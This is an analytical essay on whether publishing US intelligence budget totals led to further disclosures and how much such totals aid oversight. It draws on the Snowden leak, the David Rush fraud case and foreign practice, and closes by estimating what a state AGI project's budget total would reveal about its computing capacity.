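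Stevens predicted only that people would ask for more, and they did. Asking does no harm by itself, so the objection holds only if the demands succeed and the resulting disclosures reveal something damaging. Congress could require more detail by law, courts could order it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), or officials could reveal it while defending their budget.

Not every intelligence official expected publishing the total to lead to further disclosures. Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director of central intelligence, told the Senate intelligence committee in 1991 that he was prepared to publish the total and then "defend to the public why 10% of our total defense efforts" was a reasonable share for intelligence. He could make that argument without disclosing program details, although Woolsey would presumably have said that critics would then ask what the 10 percent bought.

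### Congress and the agency totals

Congress asked for further disclosure after 2007, adding the president's budget request in 2010. That same year, the Defense Department voluntarily began publishing totals for the Military Intelligence Program (MIP). The department added its own budget request in 2012, which the Federation of American Scientists (2014) called "a genuine reduction in official secrecy".

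The government published one annual intelligence budget figure in 2007 and four in 2012, so opponents who said it would not stop at one number were right. But all four are totals, and none shows which agency received the money or why the amount changed.

A total for each agency would be the obvious next step, and people wanted one long before 2007. In the 93rd Congress (1973–1974), a special Senate committee on secret documents recommended a separate line in the defense appropriations bills for each major intelligence agency. The Pike Committee asked for agency totals in 1976. At a 1996 hearing, Senator Bob Kerrey said that "several of the other lines of the budget" should be public as well as the total, and in 2004 the 9/11 Commission asked for agency totals again. The government was keeping the current total secret on all four occasions, so publishing it cannot have created the demand.

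Congress came closest to acting on further disclosures just before it passed the law requiring publication of the total. Senate bills of 2006 and January 2007 would have required the Director of National Intelligence to study whether to publish a figure for each of the intelligence community's 16 members at the time. Section 601, the provision that became law, did not require a study.

The most widely supported attempt came in January 2014, when Representative Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Intelligence Budget Transparency Act. According to ProPublica's *H.R.3855*, the bill would have required the president's budget to state the amount proposed for each agency's intelligence work and an estimate for each of the next four years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Some Legislators Seek More Intelligence Budget Disclosure* reported Lummis as saying that publishing each agency's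 total would promote accountability "without compromising our national security interests".

The four-year estimates made that claim harder to defend. The 9/11 Commission had asked only that the amounts appropriated be published. The bill would also have shown foreign governments which agencies the president planned to expand, and by how much, years before those agencies received the money.

In February 2014, 62 lawmakers also asked President Obama to publish agency totals with his next budget, which he could have done without a new law. Lee Hamilton, former vice chairman of the 9/11 Commission, endorsed the request and called such figures "the first step toward accountability and oversight", according to iBrattleboro's *Welch* (2014). An opponent could fairly quote that remark as a sign that some supporters would want further disclosures.

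The bill to take this first step had 61 cosponsors, 39 Democrats and 22 Republicans, but the House sent it to the Budget Committee and took no further action, according to LegiScan's *US HB3855*. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon joined Lummis and Peter Welch of Vermont in introducing a new version in 2015. The Office of Sen. Wyden's *Wyden, Welch, Lummis Introduce Legislation to Require Transparency in Intelligence Budgets* noted that agency toplines were still classified. By the 2017–2018 Congress, the House version had five cosponsors and the Senate version had one, Rand Paul, and neither received a committee vote, according to Causes' *Should the Presidential Budget Include the Total Amount Requested*.

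One likely reason for this weak pressure is that Congress does not need public explanations to do its work. Welch complained that agency budgets were "largely unknown" to most members, which is probably true, since few go to read the classified figures. But a member who wants to know why the total rose can find out without a public disclosure.

The Congressional Research Service raised the concern in 2007 that publishing the national total might lead Congress to pass a separate appropriations bill for intelligence, which would make it harder to move money between intelligence and other defense programs. Congress has not passed such a bill.

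### The courts

Courts have been even less willing than Congress to make agency budgets public. Aftergood's suit over figures from 1947 to 1970 also sought the totals of individual agencies, and in 2005 Judge Urbina let the CIA withhold them. His one exception was the 1963 figure, which the CIA had already released by accident. This suggests that when the government officially discloses a figure, it can lose the right to withhold that figure, but not related ones.

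Judge Hogan had reasoned similarly about the 1999 total. His ruling was a defeat for supporters of disclosure, but it also weakens the slippery-slope objection. If releasing two totals could not force the government to release a third, releasing a total is unlikely to force it to release the CIA's share.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) took a similar position after the 2007 law. In the summer of 2008, months after publishing the 2007 total, it concluded that the 2006 total was still "properly classified". The Federation of American Scientists doubted that both decisions could be correct. Aftergood later obtained the totals for 2006 and 2005. Requesters did therefore get more once the annual figure was public, but only these two totals, both at least four years old by then.

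### What officials have volunteered

Woolsey worried most that officials themselves would find it hard to defend the total without explaining it. In practice, they have published it and declined to discuss it.

ODNI ended its October 2025 announcement of the national total with the standard statement that "there will be no other disclosures of currently classified NIP budget information", except for appropriations that are already unclassified. It used nearly identical words in April 2026, when it published the request for 2027. The Department of War also refuses to release any other figures or program details for the MIP.

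Even a 49 percent jump in the MIP request for 2027 did not lead the Defense Department to explain the increase. The Center Square's *Military spy budget surges 49%, details secret* complained that taxpayers had "no visibility" into the cause. When the department published the MIP appropriation for 2026 in October 2026, it again withheld everything else, Newsroom America reported.

Officials may have found it easier not to explain the increase because the president was also asking to raise total defense spending by 44 percent, to $1.5 trillion. Readers could assume that military intelligence spending was growing with the rest of the defense budget, whether or not that was the main reason. An equally large increase in a year when the rest of the defense budget was flat would better test whether officials can publish the total without explaining it.

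Officials discuss intelligence spending in public, but mostly in general terms. At a House hearing in April 2026, Bradley Hansell, the under secretary of war for intelligence and security, testified about resources and priorities for 2027 and outlined four lines of effort (Vergun, 2026, *Department official details DOW's intelligence, security priorities*). Officials also gave such testimony when the total was secret, and were sometimes more specific, as Tenet was about counterterrorism in 2002.

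Officials also published some dollar amounts while the overall total was still secret. In 2004 the Pentagon disclosed that it wanted about $4.1 billion for intelligence research and development and $544 million for procurement, according to Military.com's *PENTAGON RELEASES INTEL BUDGET*. Officials therefore did not need to publish the total before releasing details.

Publishing the total makes it riskier for officials to describe a program's budget as a percentage. If an official says that a program takes 5 percent of the National Intelligence Program (NIP), anyone can multiply that by the $73.3 billion appropriated for 2025 and get about $3.7 billion. Without an official total, the listener could only estimate the amount. Officials must therefore be as careful with percentages as with dollars. This drawback is real but modest, because they can avoid giving percentages.

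The record since 2007 shows that officials can publish the total without disclosing more, but not that this happens automatically. Decades of warnings about a slippery slope may be part of why they have refused to go further. The Federation of American Scientists declared the slippery slope argument "conclusively disproven" in October 2008, only a year after the first release under the new law. That was too soon to say, but agency totals have now stayed secret for nearly two decades, which makes the case much stronger.

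### The 2013 leak

The public saw agency totals once, in August 2013, when The Washington Post published parts of a 178-page summary of the NIP request for fiscal year 2013. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had given the summary to the newspaper. West Hawaii Today carried the Post's story as *Washington's $52.6B 'Black Budget' exposed* (2013). The $52.6 billion in the headline was the only important figure that was not secret, because the government had published the size of the request the year before.

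The new information was in the breakdown. The amounts below come from the Federation of American Scientists and the Pew Research Center, except for the official total, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published.

| Request for fiscal year 2013 | Official figure before the leak | Leaked figure |
|---|---|---|
| Whole NIP | $52.6 billion | $52.6 billion |
| CIA | none | $14.7 billion |
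| NSA | none | $10.8 billion |
| Covert action | none | about $2.6 billion |
| Intelligence from openly available sources | none | $387 million |

The documents also showed the size and structure of the workforce and several years of spending. The CIA's budget had grown 56 percent since 2004. Some other figures were less surprising. CNN Money had estimated two months earlier that the NSA cost about $10 billion a year, and that estimate was only 7 percent too low. The Post withheld about 90 percent of the detailed budget book because so much of it was sensitive.

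The total could be misread even with the leaked documents. The request for 2013 was $52.6 billion, but automatic cuts left the agencies with 9 percent less than in 2012. The Christian Science Monitor's *Edward Snowden leaks again* reported the $52.6 billion as spending, about 2.4 percent less than in 2012. Readers learned the size of the cut only when the official appropriation figure came out.

The leaked figures also help explain why officials distinguish between publishing the total and publishing agency figures. A new $1 billion program would have added 1.9 percent to the whole NIP request, which is easy to miss among the usual changes, but more than 9 percent to the NSA's. Agency figures would also have shown an analyst which agency was running the program, and so roughly what kind of intelligence it collected. Someone can therefore consistently support publishing the total and oppose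 publishing agency figures.

Snowden's leak is not evidence that publishing a total leads to further disclosures. The objection is that officials will reveal secrets because they have to explain a published number. Snowden was not explaining anything for the government. He took documents that the agencies prepare for Congress every year, whether or not the total is public. The House Appropriations Committee had accidentally released the same kind of information in 1994, three years before the first official release of a total.

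The Post would surely have been at least as interested in the documents if the total had also been secret, though publishing the total may have made journalists more curious about the rest.

Events after the leak are better evidence, and they count against the objection. HuffPost connected the leaked budget with the 2014 bill to publish agency totals, so the leak probably increased the pressure on officials. Officials could also no longer hide the 2013 agency figures from foreign governments, because newspapers had published them. Even so, they did not start publishing agency totals for later years.

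### Other democracies

Stevens was wrong when he told the Senate in 2004 that no other nation revealed what it spent on intelligence. Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had been publishing intelligence budgets for years, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the Brown Commission had pointed to Britain and Australia in 1996.

Britain, the closest parallel to the United States, publishes one total for its three main agencies: MI5, which handles domestic security, the Secret Intelligence Service (often called MI6), which spies abroad, and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. The UK government's *Security and Intelligence Agencies Financial Statement 2024-25* (2025) puts their combined spending at £5.21 billion for the year to March 2025, 7 percent more than the year before. Parliament had approved £5.67 billion.

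Britain's published statement is more informative than the American total because it shows what the agencies spent as well as what the legislature provided, and separates day-to-day costs (£3.82 billion) from capital investment (£1.39 billion). But the British government does not publish a figure for each agency. The state auditor checks each agency's accounts, and the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee can see them, but they remain secret. The statement also omits the usual note on spending by budget line, for national security reasons. Britain was already publishing its total in 1996 and has kept the agency figures secret for the roughly three decades since.

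Members of Parliament ask what the total includes. UK Parliament's *Intelligence Services* (2025) records that in June 2025 James Cartlidge asked the Treasury how much of the intelligence account the government was now counting as defense spending in its reports to NATO. American opponents of disclosure feared this kind of question, but the Treasury could answer it with a single amount, without revealing anything about any operation or agency.

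Britain's experience is better evidence of how officials behave after the total is published than of how hard an independent legislature might push for further disclosures. A British government usually has a majority in the House of Commons and can defeat a bill it dislikes, while Congress can pass a disclosure law that the president does not want.

Australia goes further than either country. Its annual budget papers include separate budgets for individual agencies, including the one that spies abroad. The Canadian figures that Aftergood cited in court in 2003 were also for a single agency. These examples show that a close US ally can publish agency totals and still run a secret service. Doing the same could still harm the United States, since its agencies are much larger and foreign governments have more reason to study them.

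### Whether the total became a reason to refuse more

The American record is also open to the opposite complaint, that officials publish one number and then use it to justify withholding everything else. Tenet drew his "firm line" in the same 1997 statement that released the first total, and ODNI and the Department of War still refuse to release further details each time they publish a new figure. The government can publish a $50.0 billion total for the MIP, explain none of it, and say that it has been open, while the public learns almost nothing about the program.

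Agency totals were already secret before the government began publishing an annual total, so its publication did not start that secrecy. Judge Urbina refused to order the release of agency totals in 2005, when the government was publishing no current figure. In its standard statement, ODNI also cites classification as the reason for withholding further figures, and does not suggest that the total has satisfied the public's right to know.

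A weaker version of the complaint is more plausible. While even the total was secret, supporters of openness had a grievance that was easy to explain to voters. The 2007 law removed that grievance by requiring the total to be published. Supporters were left asking for agency figures, a demand that is harder to defend and interests fewer people. The transparency bill's House cosponsors fell from 61 to five, which fits this explanation, but a simpler one is that interest faded as the Snowden leak receded.

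Refusing to disclose more may also have been necessary to get any figure published. Tenet and many members of Congress were more willing to accept publishing a total if it came with a promise to disclose nothing further. That promise is not binding. ODNI's wording covers only "currently classified" information, so the executive branch could declassify the agency totals in any year without a new law.

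## What a total contributes to oversight and what it misses

If officials publish only a total and refuse to explain it, the total has to be of some use on its own. In a statement opposing one disclosure bill, the White House said the figures "would provide no meaningful information to the general American public" but would give adversaries "significant intelligence", according to the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *White House “Strongly Opposes” Intel Budget Disclosure*.

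Both claims could be true, because a foreign service that already has other information may learn more from a total than a voter does. The federation replied that a sum covering more than a dozen agencies had practically no intelligence value. That reply also creates a problem for supporters of disclosure, because a figure too general to help a spy might not help a taxpayer either. Their best answer is that a spy wants to know what the money buys, while a taxpayer can learn something from the amount alone.

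### Comparing intelligence with other spending

The $101.1 billion that Congress provided for fiscal year 2025 is roughly $300 per person in the country. Voters can compare that with other things they want the government to buy.

The totals also let the public check whether intelligence is getting a larger share of defense spending, which would be impossible without the figure for the Military Intelligence Program (MIP). The combined request for both intelligence programs was $115.5 billion for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, or about 11 percent of the defense budget. For 2027 it rose 14 percent to $131.9 billion, but the president also asked for $1.5 trillion for defense, so intelligence's share would fall to about 9 percent. (The shares are approximate because some national intelligence money lies outside the defense budget.) Taken alone, the 49 percent rise in the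 MIP request for 2027 could give the misleading impression that the president wanted to shift defense money toward intelligence.

Journalists use the totals to give readers a sense of scale. At the end of May 2012, The Washington Times (2012) reported that the House had passed an intelligence bill by 386 votes to 28. The bill cut spending by 4 percent from the year before, but the dollar amounts for both years were secret, so the newspaper gave the latest published figures, which totaled $78.6 billion for 2011. Readers could estimate from these that the House had voted to cut about $3 billion.

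The same vote shows that the total plays a small part in the formal process. Members approved amounts the public could not see, and the most recent published appropriation was for a year that had ended eight months earlier.

Evidence that publishing the total has changed a budget decision is harder to find. In the 1990s, both supporters and opponents of publication expected it to bring demands for cuts. Combined intelligence appropriations fell by 17 percent between 2010 and 2015, but Congress was also restraining most other spending in those years. They then rose by 59 percent between 2015 and 2024, while the government published the totals every year.

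### A less distorted defense budget

Publication also lets readers correct the defense budget for the civilian intelligence money hidden in it, but only roughly. The hidden money is mainly the CIA's, and the total for the National Intelligence Program (NIP) does not show the CIA's share. In the leaked request for 2013, that share was $14.7 billion, or 28 percent of the program. For other years, readers know only that the hidden money cannot exceed the whole NIP.

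Moving the program out of the defense budget would fix the problem properly, as the 9/11 Commission wanted, but Congress has repeatedly refused. A spending bill for 2013 barred officials from using any funds even to "plan" the separation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Bars Removal of Intelligence Spending from DoD Budget*. Readers therefore still have to adjust the defense budget for intelligence spending, and the published total helps them do so.

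### Whether releasing harmless facts protects the other secrets

Supporters also argue that the government can protect dangerous secrets more easily if it stops withholding harmless facts. Employees may follow secrecy rules more willingly if they think the secrets matter, and judges and voters may be more willing to believe officials who say a disclosure would cause harm.

It is plausible that publishing the total builds public trust and discourages leaks, but this is very hard to test. Snowden leaked the detailed intelligence budget six years after annual publication began, so releasing the total did not stop him. In July 2026 Rick Crawford, who chairs the House intelligence committee, said that "many Americans no longer trust the institutions" that gather intelligence. He blamed this on officials who manipulated intelligence, not on secret budgets (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairman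 Crawford Opens Full Committee Markup on the FY27 Intelligence Authorization Act*, 2026). Trust might be lower still if the total were secret, but nobody can measure that.

One modest gain from releasing the total is that officials no longer have to defend under oath a claim of harm that many people found hard to believe. But the change may also have given skeptics a reason to doubt the next sworn prediction. Tenet swore in 2003 that releasing the total would cause "serious damage", and the Department of War now states that releasing its own total jeopardizes nothing.

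### Two requests for $81.9 billion

When ODNI announced that the NIP request for 2027 was the same as for 2026, it did not explain why.

An unchanged request may mean that the president wanted the agencies to carry on as before, or that the president intended a cut, since 3 percent inflation would reduce what the money could buy by about $2.4 billion. The agencies might also have planned to replace $10 billion of old programs with new ones, either ending the old programs or moving them into the Military Intelligence Program. The two requests may also differ slightly, because the Office of the Director of National Intelligence rounds to the nearest $100 million.

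The published total does not show outsiders how much is spent on a particular subject. The House intelligence committee's bill for 2027 would "significantly" increase funding for the use of frontier AI models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, in intelligence and cyber work. The unclassified text gives no amount, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). If Congress tripled that spending and cut other intelligence spending by the same amount, the published total would not change.

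The $81.9 billion total also doesn't show whether the NIP includes any money for the intelligence community's work on a quantum computer that could break codes. An anonymous source quoted in The Record's *An intelligence budget 'super user' job* said that billions of dollars were going toward it and suggested that it would eventually cost "tens of billions".

### The David Rush case

The total is even less useful for detecting theft. On May 19, 2026, FBI agents searched the Virginia home of David Rush, a former senior CIA officer, and arrested him. They seized more than 300 one-kilogram gold bars worth over $40 million, according to an FBI affidavit described in OPB's *Former senior CIA officer took home gold bars and millions in cash* (2026).

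In June the press reported a more elaborate allegation, that Rush had set up a fraudulent special access program, a classified program closed even to most people with high security clearances. The Washington Examiner's *Ex-CIA official stole $40 million in gold by making fake spy program* (2026) credited this to The Washington Post. At a hearing that month, his lawyer, Jessica Carmichael, said that Rush had obtained the gold properly, kept it locked in a safe and "never claimed" that it was his.

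On October 6 Rush pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud. He admitted inventing classified programs to divert nearly $200 million and agreed to forfeit $194 million, according to CBS News' *Ex-CIA official found with gold bars admits to sprawling scheme* (2026). The Justice Department puts the government's total losses at about the same amount.

According to Associated Press' *Former CIA official accused of stealing $40M in gold bars pleads guilty* (2026), the court filing that accompanied the plea says Rush made up a "highly classified" program to justify buying luxury property in Florida, which he meant to resell for his own profit. He made up a separate "sensitive government activity" to get the gold. He had about $145 million transferred to a holding company and used the money to buy four properties. The term "special access program" comes from the June press reports, and the words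 quoted from the filing are less specific.

Prosecutors had also accused Rush of collecting tens of thousands of dollars in military leave pay after he left the Navy Reserve, and of lying about his education and military record. He pleaded guilty only to the single count. A judge is due to sentence him on January 28, 2027, and he faces up to 20 years in prison.

The fraud was tiny beside the intelligence budget:

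$200 million ÷ $115,500 million = 0.0017, or 0.17 percent of the combined request for 2026

The government publishes its totals to the nearest $100 million, so the whole fraud, about $200 million, would change the last published digit by about two. The National Intelligence Program (NIP) total alone usually changes by nearly twenty times that amount from one year to the next.

Even a fraud a hundred times bigger could have been just as invisible. Rush diverted money the government already had, so he did not need Congress to provide more, and an appropriation is the same size however the money is used. Publishing what the agencies actually spent, as Britain does, would not have exposed him either, since the accounts would have shown the $145 million as spent. A figure for each agency would not have helped, because the loss, about 1.3 percent of the CIA's leaked request for 2013, would not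 have changed the CIA's figure.

Secrecy probably made the fraud easier. According to the filing, Rush combined his "legitimate government authority" with made-up credentials so that people would trust his directions, and he falsely claimed that high-ranking officials had authorized the program. In an ordinary department, a colleague who doubted a purchase could look up the program behind it, but someone without access to a secret program may be unable even to ask whether it exists.

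John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, said that an internal investigation found the evidence and that the agency immediately told the FBI. By his account, people with access to the agency's records caught Rush, but only after he had taken a great deal of money.

### The White House review

The president's budget office, OMB, was already examining secret intelligence spending when the FBI arrested Rush. OMB's director, Russell Vought, set up a small team in early 2025, and the work sped up after the arrest. NBC News reported this in November 2026, according to Raw Story's *CIA stonewalls the White House as the probe into its black budget* (2026), citing four people who knew about the review. They said the review was meant to find out whether the agencies had misspent money over years of clandestine operations.

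The Record reported that Vought had personally taken over managing the agencies' classified budgets. Amaryllis Fox Kennedy, who previously did the job, said in an interview that she quit over the CIA's use of taxpayers' money.

Two of NBC's sources said the CIA had made the review difficult. One said CIA employees often came to meetings without answers to questions the budget office had already asked. A CIA spokesperson called the allegations "demonstrably false and inaccurate". The White House did not directly address the dispute but said every agency was "in lockstep" with President Trump.

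Outsiders have no good way to tell who is right. The accusers are anonymous, the programs are classified, and both sides have a reason to slant their accounts. Trump had said he wanted Vought to "dismantle the deep state", and the CIA would be unlikely to admit obstructing the White House if it had done so. One source called the Rush case "just the tip of the iceberg", but that remark can't replace the review's findings, which are not public.

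OMB cannot compel anyone to talk, but it controls how appropriated money is handed out, and since 1949 the CIA has needed the budget office's approval to receive money from other agencies. If NBC's sources are right, OMB still struggled to learn how the CIA had spent its money, even with that leverage. Voters cannot learn this from a single annual total.

### Work for auditors, inspectors general and committees

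Most questions about secret spending therefore need someone who can see the records.

| Question | Who can answer it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the country spend on intelligence? | Anyone | The published totals |
| Did the money go where the accounts show it going? | Auditors | Contracts, invoices and payment records |
| Did an official lie or steal? | Inspectors general and the FBI | Witnesses, messages and financial records |
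| Is a program worth its cost? | Congressional committees | Program budgets and results |

Even the congressional committees entitled to the records do not always get them. Federal News Network reported that, according to the House bill for 2027, a "significant" amount of intelligence funding does not appear in the budget justification materials that agencies send to the committees. This gap is more serious than anything missing from the public total, because Congress is supposed to see the details on the public's behalf. The bill would require a "full, complete, and accurate cost" for every program, project and activity in the NIP. With that list, a staff member could at least check whether a program someone had mentioned was real.

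The House Intelligence Committee (2026) presented the bill partly as a response to Rush. The bill would forbid the agencies to conceal financial information from the intelligence committees. That may well be a good rule, but it would not necessarily have stopped Rush, because he was deceiving his own colleagues and an agency cannot report a fraud it has not noticed.

Auditors would have had a better chance of noticing, because they could have followed the $145 million to the holding company and asked what the government had received in return. Intelligence agencies have had to produce audited financial statements since 2014, but only one has ever received a clean audit, meaning that the auditors found its accounts reliable in all important respects. One of The Record's anonymous sources said that the CIA "has never been audited", which seems to conflict with the 2014 requirement unless the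 source meant that the CIA had never passed an audit. Even a clean audit would not have guaranteed Rush's discovery. Auditors usually test samples and look for errors large enough to mislead a reader of the accounts, and 1 percent of an agency's budget might be too small.

Inspectors general investigate particular people and take complaints from employees, so they can act on suspected misconduct long before it shows up in the accounts. The House bill would give the intelligence community's inspector general the same law enforcement powers as inspectors general in cabinet departments. Christopher Fox, the current inspector general, argued that these powers would help the office find misconduct sooner, preserve evidence and protect whistleblowers. Fox has an interest in expanding the office's powers, and the CIA caught Rush without them. Still, finding him a year earlier might have saved much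 of the money.

The Senate's version of the bill includes smaller measures, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. An agency's general counsel would have to tell the intelligence committees whenever the agency referred a current or former employee to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. Inspectors general would have seven days to give security guidance to a whistleblower who planned to contact the committees.

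Congressional committees have to judge whether the spending is worthwhile. An agency can account for every dollar and still waste money on a satellite nobody needs. The Record's source asked whether the CIA was paying for some things "just because we've done it for the last 30 years". An auditor could not answer that, and an inspector general would have little reason to look into it unless someone alleged mismanagement.

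Crawford called the House committee the American people's "eyes and ears" for activities that the government keeps from public view, but the committees depend on the agencies for what they see. Banco and Landay reported in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (November 2026) that intelligence sharing with Congress on Iran and other threats had slowed and at times stopped. Their report concerns intelligence, not budget records, but the same agencies control both.

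The Senate committee also complained that secrecy barriers between the military's special access programs and those of the intelligence agencies "impede oversight" of work in space. It plans to continue holding a yearly briefing at which officials must make all the relevant compartmented information available.

The public cannot tell from the total whether those who oversee the intelligence agencies are doing the job well. Audit results would be more useful. The House committee disclosed in an unclassified bill that only one intelligence agency had ever had a clean audit, and the disclosure revealed no program or dollar amount. Congress could require every agency to publish its audit result each year, so that voters would know which agencies could account for their money. It could require the same of a state AGI project.

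## What a spending total would reveal about a state AGI project

As of early December 2026, the United States had not announced a state AGI project, so any account of what its budget would reveal has to rely on proposals, most of which are vague about money.

### Proposals and existing programs

The best-known proposal for a state AGI project comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security risks of trade with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 members approved the report.

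Much of the money would go to private companies. Under the commissioners' recommendation, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and would provide "associated funding". The secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX rating", the top priority in the defense supply system, which puts the project's orders ahead of other customers'. The commissioners named no sum, and their recommendation does not mention publishing one.

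Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted something bigger earlier in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the essay *Situational Awareness*, he expected the leading AI companies to merge under government leadership and Congress to "appropriate trillions for chips and power". He did not say there whether the public would see the sum. So far, spending on anything like that scale has come from companies. The four largest cloud companies made $413 billion in capital investments in 2025, and projections for 2026 ran from $600 billion to $700 billion, according to Quartz (2026).

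The government's largest announced AI research effort is the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025. The Energy Department leads it and wants to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). By July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). In October the department announced another $159 million in awards (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

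Officials publish these sums readily, but the sums do not give a spending total. The $5 billion is a commitment by several agencies, the $159 million is a batch of awards, and the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) adds "billions in public-private partnerships". A reader cannot tell how much these overlap or how much of the money is new. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027.

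The Department of Energy's use of the phrase "super intelligence" to describe Genesis is not evidence that the department is trying to build AGI. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes 297 projects that advance "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". But Riley (2026) reports in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* that President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

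The same goes for the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced on October 4 to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it and also publishes the NIP total. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) mentions no budget for the task force.

Some newer proposals would have the government take over AI companies. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories "operated under democratic control" if both fail in the financial markets. Democratic control would be hard to reconcile with a secret budget. Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) calls for the government to seize the AI companies and give their owners "$20 and bus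 fare".

If the government seized computers instead of buying them, its published spending total would no longer indicate the project's size. The government could acquire billions of dollars' worth of computers in a year when the total covered little more than salaries and electricity.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favors an international project over a national one. Several governments would presumably share the cost, and each would want to know what the others had paid.

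### How the Manhattan Project hid its money

The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for anyone who wants public accounts, because most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. The project cost about $2 billion. The first funds came from money President Roosevelt controlled, and later funds were listed under broad headings in the War Department's appropriations. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told three House leaders about the bomb so they could get the next appropriation through without explaining it to their colleagues. Senate leaders got a similar briefing that June.

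As a senator, Harry Truman chaired a committee that investigated waste in war spending. When it began to ask about a huge plant in Washington State, Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to leave the matter alone, and he agreed. In August 1945 Truman, by then president, announced the bombing of Hiroshima. In the same statement he revealed the atomic bomb project to the public and said that "we have spent two billion dollars" on it.

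Hiding that much money was possible because the bomb accounted for less than 1 percent of the roughly $300 billion the United States spent on the war. A $60 billion AGI project would equal about 7 percent of the main defense appropriations for fiscal year 2026. If officials put it in the NIP, it would raise the 2025 total by 82 percent. They could still spread the money across many accounts, but it would be harder to hide than Stimson's spending was.

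The Manhattan Project's concealment also worked better against Congress than against the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the project, including physicist Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes the leading American AI companies as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning the Chinese Communist Party already has access to them. If that is right and a state project inherited the problem, a secret budget would hide the spending mainly from Americans.

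One good reason for keeping the Manhattan Project's spending secret does not apply to an AGI project that the government has already acknowledged. Publishing a budget line for the Manhattan Project in 1943 would have revealed that the project existed, which was a large part of the secret. Publishing a total for an unacknowledged AGI project would likewise be a serious breach.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argued that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy. Lawfare published a proposal to model an AGI program on Apollo instead, because the moon program was broader and drew on more of society. Apollo is also a useful precedent for disclosing spending, since Congress debated NASA's budget in public during the space race with the Soviet Union.

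### From dollars to computing power

The NIP pays for many different things, but an AGI project would probably spend most of its money on computing. The AI industry measures data centers by the electric power they can draw, in gigawatts, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. An analyst who knew the project's total could estimate its computing capacity:

capacity = total × share spent on computing ÷ cost per gigawatt

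Take an invented total of $60 billion. If the project spends 50 to 80 percent of it on computing, and a gigawatt costs $35 billion to $50 billion, the two extremes are:

- $60 billion × 0.5 ÷ $50 billion = 0.6 gigawatts
- $60 billion × 0.8 ÷ $35 billion = 1.4 gigawatts

The share is a guess, because no state AGI project has published accounts to check it against. The cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity is easier to estimate. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the brokerage Bernstein estimated it at about $35 billion in 2025, while the chip designer Nvidia had given a figure of $50 billion to $60 billion. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, gives $44 billion, of which $30 billion goes to computer hardware.

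Foxconn, which manufactures AI servers, more recently estimated that data centers using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Those chips are a later generation than the ones Bernstein priced. At $47 billion per gigawatt, the $60 billion project could build between 0.64 and 1.02 gigawatts.

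| Cost per gigawatt | Capacity if 50% goes to computing | Capacity if 80% goes to computing |
|---|---|---|
| $35 billion | 0.86 GW | 1.37 GW |
| $44 billion | 0.68 GW | 1.09 GW |
| $47 billion | 0.64 GW | 1.02 GW |
| $60 billion | 0.50 GW | 0.80 GW |

The cost estimates may differ partly because of what they include in a gigawatt. Epoch AI counts only the power that the servers use, but a data center also needs power for cooling. If a site drew 1.2 gigawatts to run one gigawatt of servers, the same $44 billion would be $37 billion per gigawatt of total power.

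Even with these uncertainties, the estimate is far more informative than anything an outsider can infer from the NIP total. A foreign analyst would learn that the project could afford roughly one gigawatt of data center capacity. Meta has designed its Hyperion data center in Louisiana for five gigawatts, with two in the first phase, so the analyst would also know the project was smaller than one company's largest site.

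But that conclusion depends on the project buying its computers. The commission's plan for multiyear contracts with cloud companies suggests that the project might rent them, and renting for a year costs much less than building. Epoch AI also models the annual cost of a one-gigawatt data center, which is the right measure for rented capacity.

A rough estimate assumes that the hardware lasts five years and everything else fifteen. The $30 billion of hardware then costs $6 billion a year, and the other $14 billion costs about $0.9 billion a year. Foxconn puts electricity at $1.3 billion a year. These add up to about $8.2 billion, and staff, financing and the cloud company's profit could plausibly bring the annual rent to $10 billion. At that price, the same $60 billion would rent 3 to 4.8 gigawatts for a year.

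An outsider who did not know whether the project bought or rented could therefore say only that it had between about 0.6 and 4.8 gigawatts. The type of contract is the biggest source of uncertainty, ahead of the price of chips. Rivals may already be able to settle that question by observation, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks large sites using only satellite images and permits.

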